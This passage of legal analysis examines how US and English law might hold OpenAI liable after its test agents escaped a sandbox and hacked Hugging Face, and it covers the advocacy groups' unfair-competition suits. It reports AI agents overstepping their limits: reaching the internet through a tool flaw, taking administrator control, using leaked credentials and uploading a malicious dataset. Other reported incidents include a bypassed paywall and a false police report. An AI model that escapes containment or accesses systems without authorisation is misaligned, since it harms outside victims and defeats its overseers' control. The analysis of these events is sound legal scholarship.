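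Nobody has reliable figures for P, and jurors don't have to use the formula. It is mainly useful for showing what the two sides would argue about. A lab can fairly argue that the burden includes the knowledge it would lose by restricting a test. That argument wouldn't help OpenAI much, because it never meant the agents to have open internet access, and better isolation would have enforced a restriction it had already chosen.

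Hugging Face's best evidence of carelessness is probably the restart on 7 July, days after agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI would answer that it had first closed every route it knew about. A jury would have to decide whether a careful company would have waited until it understood what the agents had done. A delay of a few weeks seems minor compared with the harm of a break-in at another company.

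### Industry custom and the lab's own safety framework

Following industry custom is evidence of care, and falling below it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. The classic authority is another of Hand's decisions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radio receivers and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found against the tugs' owner because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

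OpenAI could point out that agents at Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into other organisations' systems in 2026. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a claimant can reply that all four companies were careless. Custom is a poor guide anyway, because the industry has only a handful of companies and they keep most of their security arrangements secret.

A lab's safety framework may be more useful evidence for a jury, because it can show that the lab foresaw a risk, knew of a precaution against it and considered that precaution affordable. If the lab then failed to take the precaution, its own document supports much of the claimant's case. But a framework doesn't set the legal standard by itself. American courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence without treating every breach of them as negligence, partly because automatic liability would penalise companies for setting themselves stricter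 rules than the law requires.

Labs use the same kind of document in their defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company replied that the model had passed thorough testing before release, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases" (quoted by Ramakrishnan). A jury can reasonably give such a result less weight if the lab chose both the test and the pass mark. A framework also proves less for a claimant if its wording is vague. Jurors learn very little from a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which gives a lab's lawyers a reason to prefer such wording.

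In 1991 the torts scholar William Powers suggested that courts might let jurors infer negligence whenever a manufacturer violates its own specifications. Ramakrishnan finds this plausible for badly assembled goods but doubts that it transfers directly to AI, because a model's dangerous tendency is usually present in every copy. A faulty brake departs from the manufacturer's design, but a model that tends to break into servers may be exactly the model the lab trained.

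American rules of evidence generally bar claimants from citing safety measures a lab adopted after an accident as proof that it had been careless, so that companies have no reason to put off repairs. Claimants can cite those measures to show that a precaution was feasible if the lab denies that it was.

### Evidence in the lab's hands

Most victims would know very little about the lab's precautions when they sued. Hugging Face would know more than most because reports on the attack have been published, but it had not obtained the complete activity records by late July.

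Courts already have a partial remedy in *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If an accident of some kind doesn't ordinarily happen without carelessness, and the defendant controlled whatever caused it, jurors may infer carelessness from the accident alone. Ramakrishnan proposes extending this with a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A victim could get its case to a jury by showing that a model had done something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or had clearly violated society's expectations of safety. Breaking into another company's servers would easily qualify. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the lab would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

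One objection to the doctrine is that lawsuits would reveal less about what companies did. Claimants who must prove carelessness uncover internal emails and test results, and the publicity can deter a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make victims with good cases bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also expects claimants to keep looking for this evidence, because proof of bad behaviour increases what juries award. In the Raine case, for example, the family alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

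A harder problem is that an escape suggests negligence only if careful labs rarely have one. As models get better at finding unknown flaws, they become more likely to escape even a well-built sandbox, so an escape is weaker evidence that the lab was careless. A claimant could respond that a careful lab would know its models could do this and would disconnect the machines running them.

### Causation

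OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack, so Hugging Face wouldn't have to trace the attacker. It would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused the attack. This would be easier to show if the complaint is that OpenAI restarted its tests too soon, because the attack came out of the restarted tests. If the complaint is that OpenAI tested its sandbox too little, Hugging Face would need to show that more testing would have found the flaws the agents used or led OpenAI to cancel the run.

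Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, expects the need to prove causation to defeat many claims against AI developers, since no one can look inside a model and trace how a missing test led to a harmful act. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning fits a lab that runs a hacking model behind weak containment, because containment is meant to prevent break-ins. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that some judges are less generous to claimants.

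OpenAI would also argue that Hugging Face's own security flaws let the agents in. In California that wouldn't defeat the claim, but it would reduce the award in proportion to Hugging Face's share of the blame.

### The rule against purely financial loss

The claim is most likely to fail because of the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered. With narrow exceptions, a claimant in negligence can't recover a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't follow from an injury to a person or damage to the claimant's property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. The harm to local businesses was easy to foresee, but the court saw no sensible way to decide which of the many people who lost money should be able to sue.

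Hugging Face had to pay for its response to the attack, but the agents didn't physically break anything. Its best argument would be that the agents damaged its property by changing a repository and running their own programs on its servers, and that rebuilding the machines repaired that damage. American courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as property damage. If the judge decided that it doesn't, Hugging Face could lose the negligence claim no matter how careless OpenAI had been.

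Hugging Face may also be able to sue for breach of contract, because OpenAI was its customer, if its terms of service forbid unauthorised access. Contract claims are normally for financial loss. Most victims of an escaped agent would have no such contract with the lab.

Ramakrishnan calls the general difficulty the "remedial black-hole problem". His example is an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. A human fraudster would have to repay the money, but software can't owe anything. The customer can't recover the money from the developer either, because under the traditional rule the developer had no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to expand the duty of care by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have to take reasonable care that their agents don't do what would be illegal for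 a person. Since that includes breaking into a computer, Hugging Face could then claim the cost of responding to the breach.

This would change the law, but the main reason for the old rule would still hold. A gas leak can cost everyone who does business in a town money, whereas the owners of the computers an agent breaks into are a limited and identifiable group. Courts would still have to decide how to treat the millions of people who use a platform like Hugging Face and might lose a day's work if it went offline.

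### Product liability and vicarious liability

Many scholars would prefer to treat AI models as products, and in 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot is one for product liability purposes. But product liability covers only harm that comes about through a sale or other commercial distribution. OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which did some of the damage, but no sale led to the break-in.

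Courts could extend product liability to a model that never leaves the company, as some extended it from sales to leases. Ramakrishnan thinks this would go much further and have awkward side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for a defect, so if courts dropped the requirement of commercial distribution to hold the labs liable, they might also hold liable a hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts it into a small app.

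The tests for a defect also fit badly. California jurors assessing a product's design are told to weigh its benefits against its risks and to consider whether a safer design was feasible. But an automated training process produces a model's weights, so developers don't design them the way an engineer designs a brake. When an agent escapes from a test, the important decisions are likely to be about containment, monitoring and whether to stop the run, and whether the model could have been designed differently may matter little.

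Product liability also mainly concerns consumers. In one case Ramakrishnan cites, victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. People harmed by an escaped research agent are in the same position, except that there isn't even a consumer whose expectations a court could apply.

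Vicarious liability might suit a lab that uses agents as it would use staff, but Ramakrishnan points out that an employer answers only for what an employee does within the scope of the job. He gives the example of an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An employer would normally not be liable if an employee did the same. The Hugging Face agents are a closer case, because they broke in to find out how OpenAI would score their work. A court could see that as a terrible way of doing the assigned job or as something outside it.

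Ramakrishnan also objects to vicarious liability on the ground that a published model no longer acts on the developer's behalf once someone else runs it. This objection has little force here, because an internal agent never leaves the lab's control in that way, even when it leaves the sandbox. But vicarious liability would still require courts to treat software as a wrongdoer, while a negligence claim only requires them to assess what the lab's people did. He therefore favours developing negligence law, whose general duty already covers internal use, stolen model weights and access given privately to an outside tester.

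### The case for strict liability

Weil thinks negligence law leaves a large gap. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of his argument, courts ask whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. Advanced AI may cause harm through behaviour that nobody can currently predict or prevent. Then there is, in Weil's words, "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken", and the victim would bear the loss. Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity and so apply strict liability.

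Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite a serious and uncontrollable risk can itself be negligent. He quotes Lord Reid, who said in an English case about a cricket ball that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". American courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. Developers instead claim to have taken reasonable precautions, probably because a jury would react badly to the other argument.

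His larger objection is that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm they cause while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose an AI tutor teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a capable hacker. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the student's crimes, and the threat of liability might lead it to stop offering good tutoring. Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan thinks such subsidies would have to be implausibly precise, since a general grant wouldn't stop a developer from removing a useful but legally risky capability.

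This argument works well for products but is much weaker for research inside a lab. No customer loses a useful service if a lab has to pay when its own test agent breaks into a stranger's server. Safety tests do benefit the public, but the lab can usually learn the same things from a properly contained test. In an internal test, the lab is also using the agent rather than selling it, and Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them.

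American courts also don't treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is in common use. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread quickly, which would weaken Weil's case. For now, though, few organisations run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards reduced. To qualify, the activity must also remain very risky when everyone takes reasonable care. So if a lab defends a negligence claim by saying that no reasonable precaution would have contained its agents, it comes close to admitting that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

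Strict liability is therefore more plausible for internal testing than for AI development in general, but it might not help Hugging Face. The company would not have to prove carelessness. However, the doctrine covers physical harm, so the company would still face the same dispute about whether it had suffered more than financial loss.

Other proposals would link strict liability to regulation or replace lawsuits. Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI systems that a specialist agency hadn't certified as safe. Jin Yoshikawa proposed in 2019 that public insurance should compensate people injured by AI without requiring them to prove fault or, in most cases, to sue. The United States runs a similar no-fault programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Such a scheme is quick and spares victims the search for evidence, but it deters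 carelessness only if riskier companies pay more, and nobody yet has the accident data to set those premiums. Ramakrishnan also asks why public insurance should cover someone injured by an AI system but not someone with the same injury from another cause.

### The position in English law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world*, the taskforce concluded that an AI system has no legal personality, so liability must fall on a company or a person. It also found that existing English law can generally handle AI disputes without wholesale reform. Contracts will usually determine who bears a loss, and where there is no contract, negligence law will often decide.

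The taskforce's statements don't bind judges, though courts may find them persuasive. Penningtons Law applies this statement to the Hugging Face intrusion and expects that a company would fail if it argued that "the AI did it". A court would look at duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. The statement also suggests that professionals might sometimes be negligent for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have, which follows the logic of *The T.J. Hooper*.

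A breached company might do no better in an English court than in a Californian one, because English judges also restrict claims for financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that batch, but nothing for the batches it couldn't process while the power was off. Hugging Face would again have to show that the agents had damaged its property and that the damage caused its costs.

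### What damages cannot do

A lab can't pay damages beyond what it owns, which affects its incentive to be careful. Ramakrishnan uses invented numbers to argue that strict liability gives a company especially poor incentives when the possible harm would bankrupt it. In his example, a developer has assets of $5 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can buy one of three safety regimes or do nothing. The second-to-last column shows the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the whole harm, and the last column shows that chance multiplied by the developer's assets.

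| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for the public. Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic regime, because its total expected cost is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful developer can escape liability. This is true if a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing.

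But under Hand's test, a developer with only the advanced regime would still be negligent, because moving to the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. If courts insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would again save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence law improves on strict liability only when courts require less care than the public needs. A real company has other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including its reputation and its employees' consciences, but neither liability rule gives it enough incentive by itself.

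There is also no loss to claim if someone stops an escaped agent before it reaches another company, even if the lab was as careless as OpenAI allegedly was. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI server in early July was such a near miss. Even a completed intrusion is hardly worth suing over if the victim loses almost nothing, as may be true of the two organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's models.

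Weil has suggested using punitive damages to address part of this problem. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add a sum for the disaster the lab risked. The lab would then pay for some of the risk while it was still solvent. But someone would first have to win a claim for the modest harm, and judges would have to estimate damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

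Liability can even make near misses harder to learn from, because a company that investigates an incident creates documents that a future claimant can use to prove what it knew. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of relying on lawsuits, since the public depends on the labs to discover and disclose the risks of their own work. He concludes that governments urgently need to regulate in advance, through public institutions or neutral experts with the power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

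## Advocacy groups sue under California's unfair competition law

By late September 2026, Hugging Face had agreed to a takeover by Nvidia and had said it wouldn't sue OpenAI. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review. On 29 September, LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Six weeks later, four other groups asked the same court to freeze five companies' development of more capable AI, and Whitmer was one of their lawyers.

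Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A UCL claim avoids two of the obstacles to a negligence claim, because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, and a purely financial loss is enough. The UCL also doesn't require a sale, so it can apply to research that never leaves the lab. The main remedy for a private plaintiff is an injunction.

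### What LASST alleges

LASST took most of its facts from OpenAI's technical report and the outside researchers' review. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's allegation that by 26 May the agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, the internal software tool they used as a message board. LASST also alleges that they seized administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, nine days before OpenAI took it offline, and that they quickly built a new board once testing resumed.

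On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal confidential information, including more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of servers. LASST also quotes an agent calling the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

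LASST draws two legal theories from these facts. The first is that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. LASST accuses the company of knowingly causing unauthorised access, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code) into Hugging Face's systems. The second is that OpenAI acted unfairly by making outsiders bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. Lotz explains that LASST is alluding in this second theory to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

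LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It also wants a general ban on unlawful or unfair practices, and its lawyers' fees. Whitmer told Lotz he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the breach a serious incident and said the company had taken several steps in response. He described the lawsuit as "completely without merit" but gave no legal reasons.

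### How a plaintiff borrows another law

The UCL relies on other laws to determine what is "unlawful." In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that the statute "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them grounds for a separate suit. A year earlier, in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*, the court had let a private plaintiff use the UCL to sue a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal law on tobacco sales gave private parties no right to sue.

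LASST's unlawfulness claim works the same way:

1. It identifies a business practice, here the way OpenAI ran its cyber tests. A single act can be enough.
2. It names a law that the practice broke, here section 502.
3. It proves every element of that law, including any mental state. The standard is the civil one, more likely than not, even though the borrowed law is criminal.
4. It shows that the practice cost it money or property.
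5. It asks for an injunction. A private plaintiff can also get restitution, meaning the return of money the defendant took from it, but not damages. Only public lawyers, such as the attorney general, can ask for civil penalties.

LASST has to sue under the UCL because section 502 itself gives a civil claim only to an owner or lessee of the computer or data who suffered a loss. That would be Hugging Face, which could ask for damages as well as an injunction. The UCL therefore changes who can bring the case and what they can win, but not what OpenAI must have done to be liable.

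### What OpenAI would have to have known

Section 502, also called the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, is easier to satisfy than the federal hacking statute because it requires knowing access rather than intentional access. In the Penal Code, "knowingly" means that a person knew the relevant facts, whether or not they knew they were breaking the law. LASST therefore doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to get into Hugging Face's systems.

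California's statute also covers someone who "causes" a computer "to be accessed". Because OpenAI set the agents running, this wording largely avoids the question of whether a software agent can access anything in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit's recent decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant doesn't rule out this reading, and a federal court's interpretation of a California statute doesn't bind California state courts.

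LASST would also have to show that OpenAI caused the access knowingly, which is difficult. On one reading, an employee had to know, while it was happening, that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Nothing made public shows this, and OpenAI says it didn't make the connection until 20 July. A looser reading would require only knowledge that the agents were getting into some outside system. The agents' use of exposed credentials on Hugging Face's platform in May would then be important evidence, if LASST could show that staff noticed at the time.

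LASST's broadest allegation is that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that the company "knew were running amok without proper safeguards". OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May, which supports some of this. But section 502 is about access to a computer, and knowing that agents are using the internet without permission only means knowing of a danger. A court would probably want evidence that somebody knew of unauthorised access to an outside system, though perhaps not to Hugging Face in particular. The contaminant claim has the same gap, since it was the agents that uploaded the malicious dataset.

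As a fallback, LASST alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact very probably exists and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Recklessness isn't enough. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert and took the affected server offline in July, which doesn't look like deliberate avoidance. But they also saw the message board in June and advised that the test could continue. Internal messages might show that somebody chose not to find out what the agents were doing. If the suit survives OpenAI's first attempt to have it dismissed, LASST could demand those messages in discovery, which may be the most useful result of the case.

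The unfairness theory avoids the question of knowing access, because a practice can be unfair without breaking another law. Courts have judged unfairness in several ways, including weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness and considering whether it offends a public policy found in a specific law. LASST's complaint about who pays for OpenAI's accidents suits the first approach. OpenAI could answer that testing a model's hacking ability benefits everyone who has to defend a network, but that justifies running the test more than it justifies using a leaky sandbox. The facts make the theory promising for LASST, but the result is hard to predict because there is no settled test.

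LASST's proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access, which section 502 already forbids. If the agents escaped again without anyone's knowledge, OpenAI could say that it had complied. The order would still make enforcement easier in a second case, because a court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an injunction. Intentionally violating a UCL injunction also carries a civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, which is not much of a deterrent to OpenAI. An order requiring particular safeguards, such as physical isolation during hacking tests, would protect outsiders better, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards were necessary.

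There must also be a real prospect that the conduct will happen again. LASST points to other intrusions, including one in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to Constantin, LASST argues that the agents will probably break out again unless the court steps in. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added and its pause in training its latest models.

### The law against blaming the AI

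LASST cites the 2025 statute on autonomous AI, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking. Under the section, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff can't defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI both developed and ran its agents, so the section applies to it on either ground.

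This rule applies only to defences, which excuse a defendant even if the plaintiff proves its case. Knowledge is part of what LASST has to prove, so OpenAI is disputing the claim itself when it denies that anyone knew about the break-in. Section 1714.46 doesn't make an agent's knowledge count as the company's. The table below applies the section to arguments that OpenAI might make. The answers are a reading of the text, since no court is known to have interpreted it in a hacking case.

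| Argument | Barred? |
|---|---|
| The agents acted on their own, so the company isn't responsible | Yes |
| No employee knew that agents were inside Hugging Face | Probably not |
| The company's conduct didn't cause the break-in | No, unless the only reason given is that the agents acted autonomously |
| Hugging Face's own security flaws contributed | No |
| The break-in did no harm to LASST | No |

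LASST could object that "nobody knew" is the forbidden defence in other words. Often no person will know what an autonomous agent is doing, so the section would achieve very little in hacking cases if ignorance remained a complete answer. This is a fair point about the law's purpose, but the legislature wrote a rule about defences when it could have written that a company is taken to know whatever its agents know. The section should matter more in negligence cases, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone knew of the intrusion and a lab might otherwise argue that its agent acted on its own.

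OpenAI could also argue that section 1714.46 doesn't apply, because it covers AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than LASST. LASST would have to answer that the harm is its own staff's lost time, which it also hopes will establish its right to sue.

### Whether a group that no agent hacked can sue

Until 2004, practically anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over technical violations and offering to drop the matter for a fee. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which restricts private suits to people who have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. Public prosecutors don't have to show any loss, so this requirement didn't apply to California's attorney general when the state filed its own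 suit in November.

LASST says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it. The loss it claims is staff time. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that its employees put other projects aside for "dozens of hours" to explain the incident to regulators, advocacy groups and the public. They had given three briefings.

The best authority for LASST is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had discouraged doctors from sending patients to providers outside its network. An association of doctors opposed this and estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can establish standing by spending resources to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission, if those resources are separate from what it spends on the lawsuit. The court had already held in *Kwikset v. Superior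 Court* (2011) that even a very small economic loss is enough, so dozens of staff hours would also suffice.

LASST can also cite *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), which involved an advocacy group with no injured members. The animal-welfare group sued the operator of a restaurant that had served foie gras despite a state ban. An appeals court let the case continue because the group had diverted resources to fighting illegal sales. LASST's mission was already to make science and technology safer before the July attack, and an escape by hundreds of AI agents obviously threatens that mission.

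OpenAI's best reply is that LASST lost nothing, because it spent its time on the kind of work it exists to do. The doctors' association had to respond because an insurer was pressuring its members, while LASST chose to give talks about something that had happened to another company. If giving those talks is enough, almost any campaign group can gain the right to sue by holding a briefing about a practice it dislikes. This is close to what voters wanted to prevent in 2004, when the findings attached to Proposition 64 criticised suits on behalf of clients who had never dealt with the defendant.

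OpenAI could add that the US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), ruling that a group can't "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant's conduct. That case concerned federal courts, so it might persuade the California Supreme Court to narrow its own rule, but a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow the Aetna decision.

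Under current law, LASST probably has the stronger argument, at least at the start, when a court assumes that the facts in a complaint are true. It may have more trouble proving those facts. Its staff includes lawyers who were deciding whether to sue, and the hours they spent preparing the case don't count. Whitmer's explanation that somebody had to sue gives OpenAI reason to ask which hours went to the briefings and which to the lawsuit. Records showing that the briefings were separate from the lawsuit and displaced other work would help LASST.

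### The November suit against five companies

The second group of plaintiffs sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. They are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation; Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and The Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

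Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack, then lists four more incidents in which the groups allege that AI agents acted without human control. Agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. News reports cited in the complaint attribute the first two of these incidents to OpenAI's models and the other two to Anthropic's. The groups have to make a case against each defendant, and an attack by OpenAI's agents doesn't prove that SpaceX did anything unlawful.

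The rest of the opening relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The groups conclude that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are continuing anyway.

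Nagle writes in *Just the Docs* that the suit contains a single UCL claim, based on the argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the groups accuse the companies of violating three California public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The groups also cite section 1714.46.

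Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Neither advocacy suit had led to a known hearing or ruling by early December.

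### What the groups want done about automated research

The groups ask for an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's current best, and for a separate ban on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny, they list recursive self-improvement first among five practices they consider unlawful, ahead of developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

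If a judge granted the freeze in full, the separate ban would add little, because no company could work on a more capable system, whether people or agents did the research. The ban would matter if the judge thought a freeze went too far and wanted a narrower remedy, since it would restrict how the labs do research without stopping all progress.

The requested ban's effect would depend on what "autonomously" means. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems "autonomously conducting or directing research" into more capable ones. Nagle mentions only directing research. In Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the ban covers work on AI that improves continuously without human oversight or intervention.

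Anthropic's index of its own automation suggests that these versions would have very different effects. A ban on research with no human in it would not require the company to change anything it has reported doing, since none of the work it measured had reached that level. But if "autonomous" means completing most of a task from a single instruction, about a quarter of the company's research would have to stop or return to closer human control. A ban on agents *directing* research might affect less than that, since both Anthropic and OpenAI say that people still decide what to work on.

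The groups could answer that human supervision at the labs is more limited than it sounds, because people review few of the transcripts that Anthropic's systems flag. That is a good reason to define "autonomously" by what people check. For example, a judge could require a named employee to approve each training run that an agent proposes. If an order used the word without defining it, the companies would probably choose an interpretation that allowed them to continue.

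The case against automated research is also partly about the future. The groups' complaint describes the labs as "rapidly approaching" the moment when AI begins to improve itself without human intervention. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, went further in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, saying that the companies "are now handing over AI research and development to AI itself". A court could order a company to stop doing what Steinhauser describes, but under the complaint's description it would have to act against a process that, by the groups' own account, hasn't fully begun.

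### The obstacles to a freeze

Public nuisance is a better fit for the groups' case than section 502, because they wouldn't have to show that anybody knew about a particular break-in, and the companies' general knowledge of the danger counts for much more. But Platkin's public version of the argument is too broad. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, he calls it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect". Carmakers and drug companies routinely sell products they know carry some risk, and their liability depends mostly on whether they took reasonable precautions and gave proper warnings.

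The groups have good evidence of fairly limited harm and weaker evidence of catastrophic harm. Agents have entered other people's systems, but better containment might stop that without ending all development of stronger models. Only the catastrophic risk could justify a freeze. The executives' warnings are striking admissions, but they are mostly about AI in general rather than any company's next model, and Altman's is 11 years old. Courts are also reluctant to forbid a future nuisance unless the harm is close to certain. A 25% chance of disaster would be an appalling risk, but it falls well short of that standard. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) similarly finds the evidence of AI systems circumventing safety controls credible and the existential claims speculative. The groups would answer that requiring near certainty makes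 no sense for a harm that nobody could repair.

The four groups also have to establish standing. They claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the acute harms that each company's models threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The Alliance for Secure AI can connect that spending to its mission fairly easily. Heat Initiative, which already campaigns against chatbots and fake images, would have to explain why automated AI research in particular threatens its work for children. The groups would also need to trace some cost to each of the five companies, which is harder than LASST's task of tracing its briefings to a single attack.

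The companies are likely to cite California's frontier AI law in their defense. Under *Cel-Tech*, a plaintiff can't use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted. The AI law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, which suggests that lawmakers expected such use to continue. The groups have a decent response, because *Cel-Tech* also distinguishes between permitting something and merely failing to forbid it, and a duty to assess a risk is hardly permission to create it. But the same distinction makes it difficult for the groups to find a public policy against automated research in a statute that doesn't prohibit it.

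Even if the groups win those arguments, a judge could still refuse to issue an injunction. California courts have sometimes declined to apply the UCL where an order would require them to make complicated economic policy or supervise an industry continuously. To enforce a freeze, a judge would have to decide whether each new model was more capable than the last, even though a model can be better at programming and worse at something else. LASST's request covers only one company and one kind of conduct that is already illegal, so a judge would have far less reason to leave the matter to lawmakers.

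## A withdrawn pause pledge, a White House accord and a binding agreement

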